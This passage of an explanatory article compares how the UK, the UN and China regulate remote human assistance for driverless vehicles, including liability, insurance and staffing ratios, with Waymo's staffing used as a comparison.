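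The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to addressing Koopman's point. Under the Act, a vehicle drives autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car would normally still count as autonomous if a specialist answered occasional questions, but it would not if someone watched its video with a brake button. For journeys without a responsible person on board, the Act provides for a licensed operator that must detect and deal with problems. Much of this depends on detailed regulations, which the government has planned for 2027.

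An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a car that is driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software's developer or the operator that employed the specialist. As in the German system, victims don't have to argue over technical details, which are left for companies with access to the data to dispute afterwards.

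The UN regulation on automated driving, which a working party agreed in draft in January 2026, sets conditions for approving vehicles, including a safety case and a system for managing safety after they go on sale. A country that adopts it can use it to check a manufacturer's remote assistance as part of the whole system, but still needs its own law on who pays.

China regulates the number of staff directly. Transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis in approved areas to rely on remote safety operators, with at least one for every three cars. By that standard, Waymo would have needed about 400 people for the average of 1,190 cars it had driving at once in February, nearly six times the staff it had. The job may be more demanding in China, since Miller says Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use people who can drive the cars remotely.

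A fixed ratio of cars to specialists makes a backlog like San Francisco's much less likely, and an inspector can check it by counting staff. But a company whose software needs less help would still have to employ as many specialists per car, and a ratio of three cars per person would remove much of the saving from taking the driver out. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer while it blocks traffic would protect other road users more directly. The company could meet that limit by adding specialists or by reducing the number of requests.
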